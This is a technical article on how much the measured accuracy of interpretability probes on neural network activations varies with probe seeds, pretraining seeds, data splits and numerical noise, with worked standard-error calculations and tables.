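# How much probe accuracy varies with probe seeds, pretraining seeds and data splits

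## What a probe accuracy is an estimate of

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry information about a property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence or the truth of a statement. Interpretability researchers use probes to study what a network represents and where, and AI companies use them to monitor deployed models with little compute. Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy, which is the share of test examples for which it predicts the property correctly. Repeating the experiment with another random seed, another data split or a newly trained copy of the network gives a somewhat different accuracy. These changes are often as large as the differences between layers that papers interpret.

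### Probes and layer-wise curves

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token (a word or piece of a word) has an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as input. To build a probe for tense, a researcher labels a few thousand sentences as past or present, runs them through the model and saves the vectors from one layer, often averaging over the tokens to get one vector per sentence. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the label from the vector, without changing the model's weights, and scores it on sentences not used in training.

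Most probes are linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the standard form:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, training sets the values of $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the resulting score into a prediction. The linear probe goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it.

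Training one probe per layer and plotting accuracy against depth gives a layer-wise curve. Alain and Bengio made one for ResNet-50, an image classifier. Their probes' error in naming the pictured object fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last of 16 blocks, with one small rise along the way. Recent work on language models computes the same kind of curve and summarizes it in a few numbers. For example, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports a peak layer and an "onset layer", the first at which accuracy reaches 0.6.

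Researchers read such results as evidence of what a network represents and at what depth. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separates true from false statements with 94% accuracy using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and takes this as a sign that the model works out truth in its early to middle layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) fits a probe at each layer to sort 1,128 prompts into six levels of cognitive difficulty, and treats success at a layer as a sign that later parts of the network can read the signal there. Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), quotes an earlier team that inferred from a successful tense probe that the network stores tense in readable form.

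High accuracy is evidence that a classifier of this type can decode the property from the activations. It doesn't show that the network uses the property, as Belinkov stresses, because the probe's training never involves the network's own task. Even decodability needs a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT language model with entirely random weights. The same paper separates two faults that critics tend to lump together. Estimation error is the scatter of a result over seeds and datasets. The other fault is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it, as when someone measures decodability and reports that the network computes the property. More seeds and more data reduce only the estimation error.

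### Four sources of variation

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend treating any measured score as one draw of a random variable. Belinkov writes probing performance as a function of the probe, the labelled examples, the network and the network's training data, which are the places where randomness can enter. When the network's training data and all deliberate choices of architecture and settings are held fixed, four sources of chance variation remain.

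- The probe seed is the random number that fixes the probe's initial weights and the order of its training examples.
- The choice of training examples matters because another few thousand labelled sentences, equally suitable, would have produced a slightly different probe.
- Test sampling error arises because the researcher measures accuracy on a finite test set, which may happen to be a little easier or harder than the population it came from.
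- The pretraining seed fixes the network's initial weights and the order of its pretraining data. Another seed gives another checkpoint, meaning another particular set of trained weights.

A data split divides the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. A new split therefore changes both the training examples and the test items, which are two of the four sources.

The simplest model of a measured accuracy $A$ adds one random term per source to a true mean:

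$$A = \mu + e_{\text{pretrain}} + e_{\text{train}} + e_{\text{probe}} + e_{\text{test}}$$

The mean $\mu$ is the accuracy that a researcher would get by averaging over every pretraining seed, every training sample of the given size and every probe seed, and by testing on the whole population of items. Each of the other terms has mean zero. If they are also independent of one another, their variances add:

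$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \sigma^2_{\text{pretrain}} + \sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \sigma^2_{\text{probe}} + \sigma^2_{\text{test}}$$

These four numbers are the variance components. Similar decompositions are common in work on evaluating language models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses two components, one for the choice of questions and one for the randomness in a model's answers.

The additive model is an approximation. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source at a time, 200 times each, and warn that the contributions they measured are not independent and so do not sum to the total. For example, one checkpoint might represent tense so cleanly that any training sample gives a good probe, while another gives good probes only from some samples. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) models this kind of dependence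 with interaction terms for pairs of sources. The four-term version is still good enough for identifying which sources an experiment has sampled and which it has left out.

The mean also depends on the population of items, and no error term accounts for a change of population. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest linear probe missed about 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks in very long ones. Testing on more short prompts would have made the first estimate more precise without showing how often the probe missed attacks in long prompts.

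### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The standard deviation describes how widely individual results scatter around their mean. If a researcher trains the same probe from 20 seeds and the accuracies mostly fall between 89.7% and 90.3%, their standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. The standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have if the whole experiment were repeated many times. For the average of $n$ independent results with standard deviation $s$, it is $s/\sqrt{n}$. Training more probes reduces the standard error of their average but leaves the standard deviation about the same, so readers need to know which of the two an error bar shows to interpret it.

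Test sampling error is the easiest component to calculate, because it follows from the accuracy and the number of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts by supposing that the test items are a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. Each item scores 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a probe with accuracy $p$, such scores have standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and so the standard error of the measured accuracy over $n$ independent items is

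$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a probe scores 0.90 on 1,000 items, the standard deviation of a single item's score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.30$. Dividing by the square root of 1,000, about 31.6, gives a standard error of 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. Halving the standard error would take 4,000 items. Bouthillier and colleagues compared this formula with the variation they saw when resampling the data in three classification tasks, and found a reasonable match.

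A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, or from about 88.1% to 91.9% in the example. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

The formula gives intervals that are too narrow on small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that nominal 95% intervals from 100 items contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that statistical software includes. For 90 correct out of 100, the Wilson interval is 82.6% to 94.5%, while the simple formula gives 84.1% to 95.9%. The simple formula also assumes that items are independent. Miller found that on a reading test with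 many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. A probe that classifies every word of a sentence has the same problem, since words from one sentence are not independent examples.

### Claims about a checkpoint and claims about a training procedure

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary across imagined repetitions of an experiment, and the researcher has to choose what changes between them. The 1.9-point interval above assumes that only the test items change, while the network, the training examples and the probe stay the same. If a claim is supposed to hold for a new draw from some source of variation, the error bar has to include that source.

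The claim "this checkpoint encodes tense at layer 8" is about one set of weights. It should hold for other probe seeds, training samples and test items, because none of these belongs to the checkpoint. It need not hold for any other checkpoint, so variation across pretraining seeds does not count as error. In the additive model, its target is $\mu + e_{\text{pretrain}}$, the average for this network. The claim "models trained this way encode tense at layer 8" is about a training procedure, meaning the architecture, data and settings that could have produced many checkpoints. Its target is $\mu$, and any one checkpoint's deviation from $\mu$ counts as error. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction for BERT in *The MultiBERTs* and pretrained the model 25 times so that others could study the procedure.

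A claim about how well a monitor works on one deployed model is a claim about a checkpoint. Kramár and colleagues built their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and how well the probes would have worked on a retrained Gemini does not affect whether they catch attacks on the existing one. The claim can also be about a single probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. Once a company has installed a particular probe, its error rate does not depend on the other seeds. But Kramár and colleagues also compared types of probe, which is a question about how to train probes, and in that comparison they included the variation over seeds.

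Sometimes a paper uses the same error bars for claims about individual models and claims about how model size matters. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty with 5 or 10 seeds, each of which reshuffled the data splits. That suits their claims about the individual models they probed. They also report, with some caution, that larger Qwen3 models tend to need fewer positive examples. Each size in that comparison is a single checkpoint, so reshuffling the splits cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the pretraining seed.

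Suppose a researcher has one checkpoint and one data split with 1,000 test items, trains the layer-8 tense probe from 20 probe seeds, and finds an average accuracy of 90%. Suppose also that the standard deviations, invented here for illustration, are 0.3 points for the probe seed, 0.5 for the choice of training examples and 1.5 for the pretraining seed. Test sampling has a standard deviation of 0.95 points, as calculated above. Averaging over the 20 probe seeds reduces only the probe-seed variance, and the other three variances add to it in full.

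| Claim about the 90% figure | What changes between repetitions | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for probes trained on these examples and tested on these 1,000 items | Probe seed | 0.07 | ±0.13 |
| The same probes, on new items of the same kind | Probe seed, test items | 0.95 | ±1.9 |
| Layer 8 of this checkpoint | Probe seed, test items, training examples | 1.1 | ±2.1 |
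| Layer 8 of models trained this way | All four sources | 1.8 | ±3.6 |

The error bar of 0.13 points is correct for the claim in the first row but nearly 30 times too small for the claim in the last. With 2,000 probe seeds, the bar would shrink to about 0.01 points, while the uncertainty about the training procedure would hardly change. The researcher could not discover this problem from the reruns, because they all use the same checkpoint. Differences between checkpoints can be substantial. When Sellam and colleagues scored gender bias with small classifiers on frozen BERT checkpoints, the checkpoints' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the 0.05 expected if pretraining made no difference.

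An error bar therefore needs a label. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist under which authors should state which factors their error bars capture, such as the train/test split or the initialization, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The caption "95% interval over 20 probe seeds, one checkpoint, one split" would let a reader place the result in the first row of the table.

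Whether the wider interval changes the conclusion depends on what the accuracy is compared with. Guessing between past and present tense gives 50% when the two are equally common, so an uncertainty of 3.6 points leaves little doubt that the probe does better than guessing. The claim that accuracy for tense peaks at layer 8, which is based on layer 7's lower score of 89%, is much less certain. Some of the error is common to both layers and cancels in the difference between their accuracies, but the error bar over probe reruns does not show how much.

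## Variation from the probe's own training and from numerical noise

The probe seed is the quickest source of variation to study, because retraining a small classifier on saved activations usually takes seconds or minutes. Changing the seed has no effect on some probes but shifts the accuracy of others by several points, although much of that shift can come from the small size of the test set. Rounding in the network's arithmetic adds further variation, usually small, even without retraining.

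### When the probe seed matters

A common linear probe is logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Training looks for the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ that minimize

$$J(w,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation vector of training example $i$, $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on its label, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The first term falls as the probe gives more probability to the correct labels. It is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. The first term can still be flat in some directions, but the penalty curves the function upward in every direction of $w$, so exactly one setting of the weights minimizes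 it. A solver run to convergence finds that setting regardless of the starting point or the order of the examples.

Rerunning such a probe with different seeds gives the same probe each time, so the variance component for the probe seed is zero. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a regularized linear classifier repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found less than 0.01% variation in its test accuracy. A probe that uses the difference between the average activations of two classes doesn't need an optimizer, so it has no seed.

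Without the penalty, the probe can depend on the seed again. If the activations have more dimensions than there are training examples, a linear boundary almost always separates the two classes perfectly. Once the probe separates them, doubling its weights lowers the loss further, so no finite weights minimize the loss and the result depends on where the optimizer stops. Under plain gradient descent, it also depends on where the optimizer starts. Each update is a weighted sum of training vectors, so any part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to all the training vectors never changes. That part doesn't affect the scores of training examples, but it shifts the scores of test examples. Starting from zero weights removes this effect.

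Hidden layers make the probe's loss non-convex. The loss has many minima, some of which give different predictions, and the initial weights affect which one the optimizer reaches. Stopping after a few steps, or when the validation score stops improving, leaves the probe partway along a path that depends on its initial weights. Optimizers that use small random batches take a different path for each order of the examples. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with all of these features to find the claims in a language model's answer and estimate how uncertain each one is. The probe has several transformer layers and about 25 million parameters in total.

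A probe's name therefore does not reliably show whether its predictions vary with the seed. A researcher can check by training the probe from two different starting points and comparing the predictions item by item. If a penalized logistic regression gives different predictions, the solver has not converged, and running it longer is better than averaging over seeds.

### Lucky seeds and small test sets

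Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested whether language models represent who is supposed to act in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where John leaves, and "John told Mary to leave", where Mary does. They wrote 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German. For each sentence, they trained a probe on the other 47 and tested it on the one left out, and they repeated the procedure with three seeds. They trained the probe, a logistic regression without a penalty, for a fixed 100 passes on activations with far more than 47 dimensions, so the conditions for a single optimum did not hold. The paper does not state what the seed controls. Leaving out one sentence at a time involves no random split, so the seed could affect only the initial weights and possibly the order of the examples.

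Lu and colleagues report standard deviations over the three seeds of 0.000 to 0.064 across seven models, using the layer with the best average accuracy in each. Gemma-4 E4B had the largest, with accuracies of 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625. These correspond to 29, 23 and 30 correct answers on the 48 test sentences, each worth 2.1 points. If the sentences were independent, the test sampling error would be about 5 points for a probe with 85% accuracy and about 7 points for one near 57%. The real error is probably larger, because the sentences are 16 originals in three translations.

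An experiment by Jordan on image classifiers shows why the second Gemma probe was not necessarily worse than the others. Jordan trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, varying only the seed. Average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best runs scored above 95%. Jordan then split the test images into two halves and checked whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run was no better than average.

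The explanation is that some test items are borderline. One run classifies them correctly and the next doesn't, more or less independently for each item, and a run that happens to get many of them right looks good on that test set. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get item $i$ wrong. If the errors on different items are independent, these flips alone give the measured accuracy a variance of $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. Jordan subtracts this from the observed variance to estimate how much the runs differ on the whole population of items:

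$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{true}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}_{\text{seeds}}(A) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

For the image classifier, the true standard deviation came out at 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the 0.149 points seen on the test set. The same calculation works for probes if the researcher saves each run's prediction for each item. For example, if 36 of the tense probe's 1,000 test items are borderline, each correct in half of the runs, and the rest never change, the borderline items produce a standard deviation of $\sqrt{36 \times 0.25}/1000$, or 0.3 points, even if every seed gives an equally good probe.

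For tasks with two classes, Jordan also derives a way to estimate the variance from a single run. It assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among items that 30% of runs label "past", 30% really are past. Consider an item that a share $q$ of runs label "past". The chance that a random run gets it wrong is $2q(1-q)$, and the variance of its score across runs is half that, $q(1-q)$. Summing over items gives a variance of about $\text{error rate}/2n$. This formula explained 99.6% of the variation in variance across 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10.

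The table applies the shortcut to the counts of correct answers used to compute the accuracies in Lu and colleagues. Its standard deviations are slightly larger than the published ones because their formula divides by the number of seeds minus one, the usual correction for a small sample.

| Model | Correct out of 48, by seed | Standard deviation over seeds (points) | Expected from flips alone (points) |
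|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 45, 45, 43 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 40, 39, 43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 48, 47, 47 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 39, 40, 40 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 30, 30, 30 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Base | 29, 23, 30 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 31, 29, 35 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

In five of the seven models, the spread is close to what flips on 48 items would produce if all seeds were equally good. The two Llama models vary less than the formula predicts, perhaps because their probes agree with one another more than calibrated networks would. Nobody has shown that probes of this kind satisfy the calibration assumption, so the last column is only a rough guide. The zero spread for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct doesn't mean that its three probes made the same predictions, since each could have got a different set of 30 sentences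 right.

Three seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If accuracies are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. With five seeds, it runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value, and with 50 seeds, from 0.84 to 1.25 times.

Jordan's result also affects how the variances add up. The test sampling formula $p(1-p)/n$ already includes the random variation in whether borderline items are classified correctly. Adding the full seed variance measured on one small test set therefore counts that variation twice. The sum should include only the true seed variance that remains after the subtraction.

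In some cases, seeds really do differ. When Jordan trained the image network for 4 passes over the data instead of 64, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points, nearly all of the 0.56 seen on the test set. Probes that stop after a few steps may vary in the same way. Networks trained on ImageNet, a larger image collection, also varied much more on test images of a different kind from the training images. Lu and colleagues' data may show a similar effect. In one check on Qwen3-14B Instruct, they held out every sentence with a given main verb, so the probe was tested on a verb that was not in its training data. The standard deviation over seeds rose in eight of ten comparisons, in one case from 0.05 to 0.13, but this is weak evidence because each comparison used only three seeds and 24 sentences.

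### What an interval over reruns covers

Some studies rerun the probe many more times and report a confidence interval. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) tested whether sentence vectors carry information in their length as well as in their direction by replacing one or the other with random values and measuring how much a probe's performance fell. The results varied between runs because the probe had a hidden layer, which made it depend on the seed, and because the random replacement values changed. Klubička and Kelleher therefore trained and tested every condition 50 times, computed a 99% confidence interval for each average, and treated two conditions as different if their intervals did not overlap.

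One of their ten tasks was to predict tense from GloVe vectors. GloVe is an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. The intact vectors scored 0.8632 ± 0.0014, and the vectors with random lengths scored 0.8594 ± 0.0013. The intervals do not overlap, so by this rule randomizing the length made a difference.

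The interval for the intact vectors reflects only variation from the probe seed. Its width implies a standard deviation of about 0.004 for single runs and a standard error of about 0.0005 for their average. The interval for the altered vectors also reflects variation from the random replacement values. Neither interval includes variation from the choice of training sentences, test sentences or GloVe vectors, because all 50 runs used the same published data and the same pretrained model.

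The published interval leaves out variation that is large compared with what it includes. For a test set of 10,000 sentences, half in each tense, a standard approximation gives an AUC of 0.86 a standard error of about 0.0037 from test sampling. The resulting 99% interval is ±0.0095, nearly seven times as wide as the published one. Much of this error cancels in a comparison between two conditions, because both use the same sentences, so the difference between 0.8632 and 0.8594 may well be real. The rerun intervals cannot show whether it is, because more runs would narrow them without adding any sentences.

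### Description length as a steadier measure

Another response to unstable accuracies is to score activations instead by how few bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, as Voita and Titov (2020) proposed in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. If the activations have a clear structure with respect to the labels, a probe learns it from little data, and the remaining labels then take few bits to transmit.

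The simpler of their two versions, the online code, cuts the data into blocks that end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the examples. The sender transmits the first block's labels at the cost of uniform guessing. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the second block, where each label costs $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gave it. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode the next block, and continue to the end. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total is

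$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels, and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks.

Voita and Titov trained part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a language model from before BERT, using five probe seeds. With one seed, the probe scored 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2. With another, it scored 97.38% and 97.48%, which reversed the order of the layers. The description lengths of the two layers differed clearly for all five seeds. In the default setup, they were 96 kilobits for layer 1 and 115 for layer 2, a gap of 20%.

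They also varied the probe's size and number of hidden layers over ten settings. The online code length ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits at layer 1 and from 107 to 116 at layer 2, so the ranges did not overlap. Layer 1 also had higher accuracy in all ten settings, so the evidence that accuracy can misorder these two layers comes from varying the seeds. Accuracy was less reliable on a control task that gives each word an arbitrary tag, which a probe can only memorize. At the input layer, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags than for the real ones in eight of the ten settings, while the code for the arbitrary tags was always longer. The length of that code still varied from 275 to 438 kilobits, so the ranking was more stable than the code lengths.

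Part of the advantage probably comes from how much data each measure uses. The online code adds up a continuous loss over about 950,000 training words and ten successive probes, whereas accuracy counts right and wrong answers on 57,000 test words. The experiments on seeds and settings cover only one pretrained model and one task, so their support for a general claim is narrow. *EigenNoise* (2022), a paper on initializing word representations, adopted description length partly because it is "more stable with respect to random initializations", but it took this claim from Voita and Titov and did not test it. Even if code length is stable for one checkpoint, it could still change by an unknown amount with another pretraining seed.

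### Numerical noise when the network runs

The same model and text do not always produce exactly the same activations. Computers round numbers, so the sum of a list can depend slightly on the order of addition. On graphics processors, that order often depends on the batch size, which is the number of texts processed together. Activations also vary with numerical precision. The 32-bit format float32 keeps about seven significant digits. Of the 16-bit formats, float16 keeps about three and bfloat16 keeps between two and three. A company may train a probe at one batch size or precision and run it at another.

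Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri ran each model at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in each of the three precisions, and recorded activations at four depths and four positions: the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. Khatri then trained logistic regressions and probes with one or three hidden layers to classify film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not. Gemma's activations exceeded the largest number that float16 can hold, and removing those cases left 768 probes. Khatri trained each probe on activations from batch size 4 at one precision and tested it on activations from the other configurations, for a total of 5,568 comparisons.

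At the prompt, accuracy stayed exactly the same in 74% of 1,392 comparisons and never moved by more than 0.47 points, which is five of the 1,066 film reviews in the test set. Khatri also ran probes at the final layer on the activations from two configurations and compared their predictions text by text. At the prompt, 0.076% of predictions changed, or about one in 1,300. When only the batch size changed under float32, no predictions changed in 201,960 evaluations, which included the generated tokens. In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved the activation vectors by about 1% of their length or less, too little to push most examples across the probe's decision boundary.

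Verdicts changed more often when the probe read generated tokens.

| Token that the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Among texts where both runs generated the same tokens | Among texts where they diverged | Average accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | – | – | 0.04 |
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
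| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

The two middle columns show why. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, and the top candidates are often nearly tied. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts and the 20th for 25%, so in those cases the probe was applied to different text. Where the recorded tokens agreed, the share of changed verdicts stayed almost flat. Accuracy at generated tokens moved by up to 2.35 points.

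Average accuracy doesn't show most of these changes. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other (6,671 against 6,813). Khatri therefore recommends reporting agreement on individual examples. An operator who acts on each alert can't rely on a monitor that flags different messages from one run to the next, even if its accuracy is constant.

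Khatri trained every probe from a single seed, so the experiment does not show whether a new probe seed would change the results by more or less than 0.47 points. The experiment also used small batches and two fairly easy tasks. Monitors that tolerate very few false alarms may be more sensitive to numerical noise, since harder examples lie closer to the decision boundary. Within those limits, researchers who probe prompts can leave numerical noise out of their error bars. Those who probe generated text can save the text once and run it through the model as input, so that every configuration processes the same text.

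Rounding can matter more during training. Jordan repeated an earlier experiment and confirmed that changing a single bit in a network's initial weights can produce as much variation as changing the seed. A probe with hidden layers may therefore give different results on another machine, even with the same seed.

### Whether to tune the seed

Researchers disagree about what to do when different seeds give different scores. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that the seed is a hyperparameter, a setting the researcher chooses, like the learning rate, and should be optimized on validation data. On this view, using a single fixed seed is risky because it underestimates what the method can do. Bethard also objects to comparing two methods by the spread of their scores over seeds, because most seeds give inferior models, which don't help in comparing the best ones, and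 a general comparison of the methods should vary the other hyperparameters too. Of 85 computational linguistics papers Bethard examined, 24 used a single fixed seed and another 24 compared methods by varying only the seed.

The opposing view, which Bethard attributes to Reimers and Gurevych (2017) and Crane (2018), is that papers should report the distribution of scores over seeds because it makes comparisons fairer. *FewNLU* (2021), a benchmark for learning from few examples, accepts that someone who wants the best possible performance could search over seeds, but it reports means and standard deviations because its aim is to compare methods.

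A good seed is worth finding only if its advantage carries over to new data. Jordan tested this by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller model, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but the true standard deviation was only 0.21, and the top 15% of seeds on validation data were just 0.09 points better than average on test data. For the larger model, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and the true figure was 2.08, so choosing a seed did help. To check this for a probe, a researcher can train it from many seeds and correlate the seeds' scores on two halves of the held-out data.

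A company that needs one working monitor loses little by choosing the best of many seeds on validation data, as Kramár and colleagues did with 100, provided that it measures the error rate on separate data. Choosing the best seed is much harder to justify when the question is what a layer encodes, since the answer should hold for any probe seed. Choosing the seed on the same data used for the reported score also inflates that score. If 20 seeds are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best will score about 0.56 points above the average by luck alone.

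Varying other hyperparameters, as Bethard advises, shows how much careful tuning matters, which is a separate question from how much results vary with the seed. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in one analysis, reporting the spread over 24 to 28 hyperparameter settings per model instead of the spread over seeds. For the probe on Mistral-7B, the AUC ranged from 0.852 to 0.928, and the middle half of the settings spanned 0.030. This spread does not give a standard error for a probe with fixed settings, because it mixes the effects of the settings with any effect of the seed. To judge whether a refinement that raised the AUC from 0.933 to 0.939 was a real improvement, a reader would need to know how much each version's AUC varies when only the seed changes.

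Averaging the outputs of probes trained from several seeds avoids having to choose a single seed. Bethard counts such ensembles among the safe uses of random seeds. For linear probes, they add almost no computation at inference, because the average of several linear scores is also a linear score.

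## Variation from the choice of training and test examples

A new data split affects a probe's accuracy by changing both the examples it learns from and the examples it is tested on. Averaging over many splits reduces both effects, but by less than the usual formula predicts.

### Separating the two effects

A researcher can separate the two effects by holding one side of the split fixed. With 5,000 labelled sentences, for example, they can set aside 1,000 for testing, divide the rest into four training sets of 1,000, train a probe on each, and score all four probes on the same test sentences. The spread of the scores then reflects the choice of training examples, along with the probe seed if the probe depends on one. To measure the effect of the test examples, the researcher can keep one probe and either apply the test sampling formula or score the probe on several separate test sets.

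*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) isolates the effect of the choice of training examples. Yen studied a language model that breaks a biography into single claims and sometimes replaces a stated fact with one it has memorized. Yen trained a probe on 852 activations from a separate dataset, in which texts contradict the model's memorized facts, and tested it on the biography claims. Across 20 redraws of the training split, with the test claims fixed, the standard deviation of the AUC was between 0.01 and 0.10, depending on the layer and the comparison. When the model generated all the claims again five times, the standard deviation was only 0.004 to 0.025, but this excludes variation from the choice of biographies, which stayed the same.

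Many probing scripts use a single random seed both to split the data and to set the probe's initial weights. The spread over seeds then combines variation from the probe seed, the training examples and the test examples. With the illustrative values for the tense probe (0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 points respectively), the spread would be about 1.1 points, and the scores alone would not show how much each source contributes. The researcher needs to know this because each source has a different remedy. Averaging over probe seeds helps with the first, more training examples with the second, and more test examples with the third.

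Using one seed for the data split and another for the probe lets a researcher measure how each affects accuracy. If the researcher makes five splits and trains four probes on each, differences within a split come from the probe seed, and the remaining differences between splits come from the data. A penalized logistic regression that has converged needs only one run per split, since its probe seed has no effect. A new split changes both the training and test examples, so separating their effects requires a fixed test set.

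### Why repeated splits are not independent

Researchers often make ten random 80/20 splits, average the ten accuracies, and divide their standard deviation $s$ by $\sqrt{10}$ to get a standard error. That formula requires independent results, but the splits share many sentences. With 5,000 sentences, any two test sets of 1,000 have about 200 sentences in common, and any two training sets of 4,000 have about 3,200 in common. If the 5,000 sentences happen to be easier than the population they came from, all ten accuracies will be too high, and $s$ won't include this shared error.

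Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out the size of the mistake. Suppose that each of $J$ splits gives an accuracy with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two accuracies have correlation $\rho$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The observed variance $s^2$ excludes the variation that all the splits share, which does not shrink as the number of splits $J$ grows. The true variance of the average is $1 + J\rho/(1-\rho)$ times as large as $s^2/J$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between results from different splits.

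The correlation is hard to estimate, because every split comes from the same dataset. Nadeau and Bengio replace it with an approximation. They suppose that the score on a test item depends on the item and on the number of training examples, but not on which training examples the classifier saw. The correlation is then the share of the data used for testing, $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{train}}+n_{\text{test}})$, and the estimated variance becomes

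$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar A) = \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2$$

For ten 80/20 splits, the factor in front of $s^2$ is $0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35$ instead of 0.10, so the standard error is $\sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.87$ times as large.

The table shows the results of both formulas for a probe with 90% accuracy on a dataset of 5,000 sentences, assuming that the approximation holds exactly, so that $s$ is about 0.85 points.

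| Random 80/20 splits | Uncorrected standard error (points) | Corrected standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

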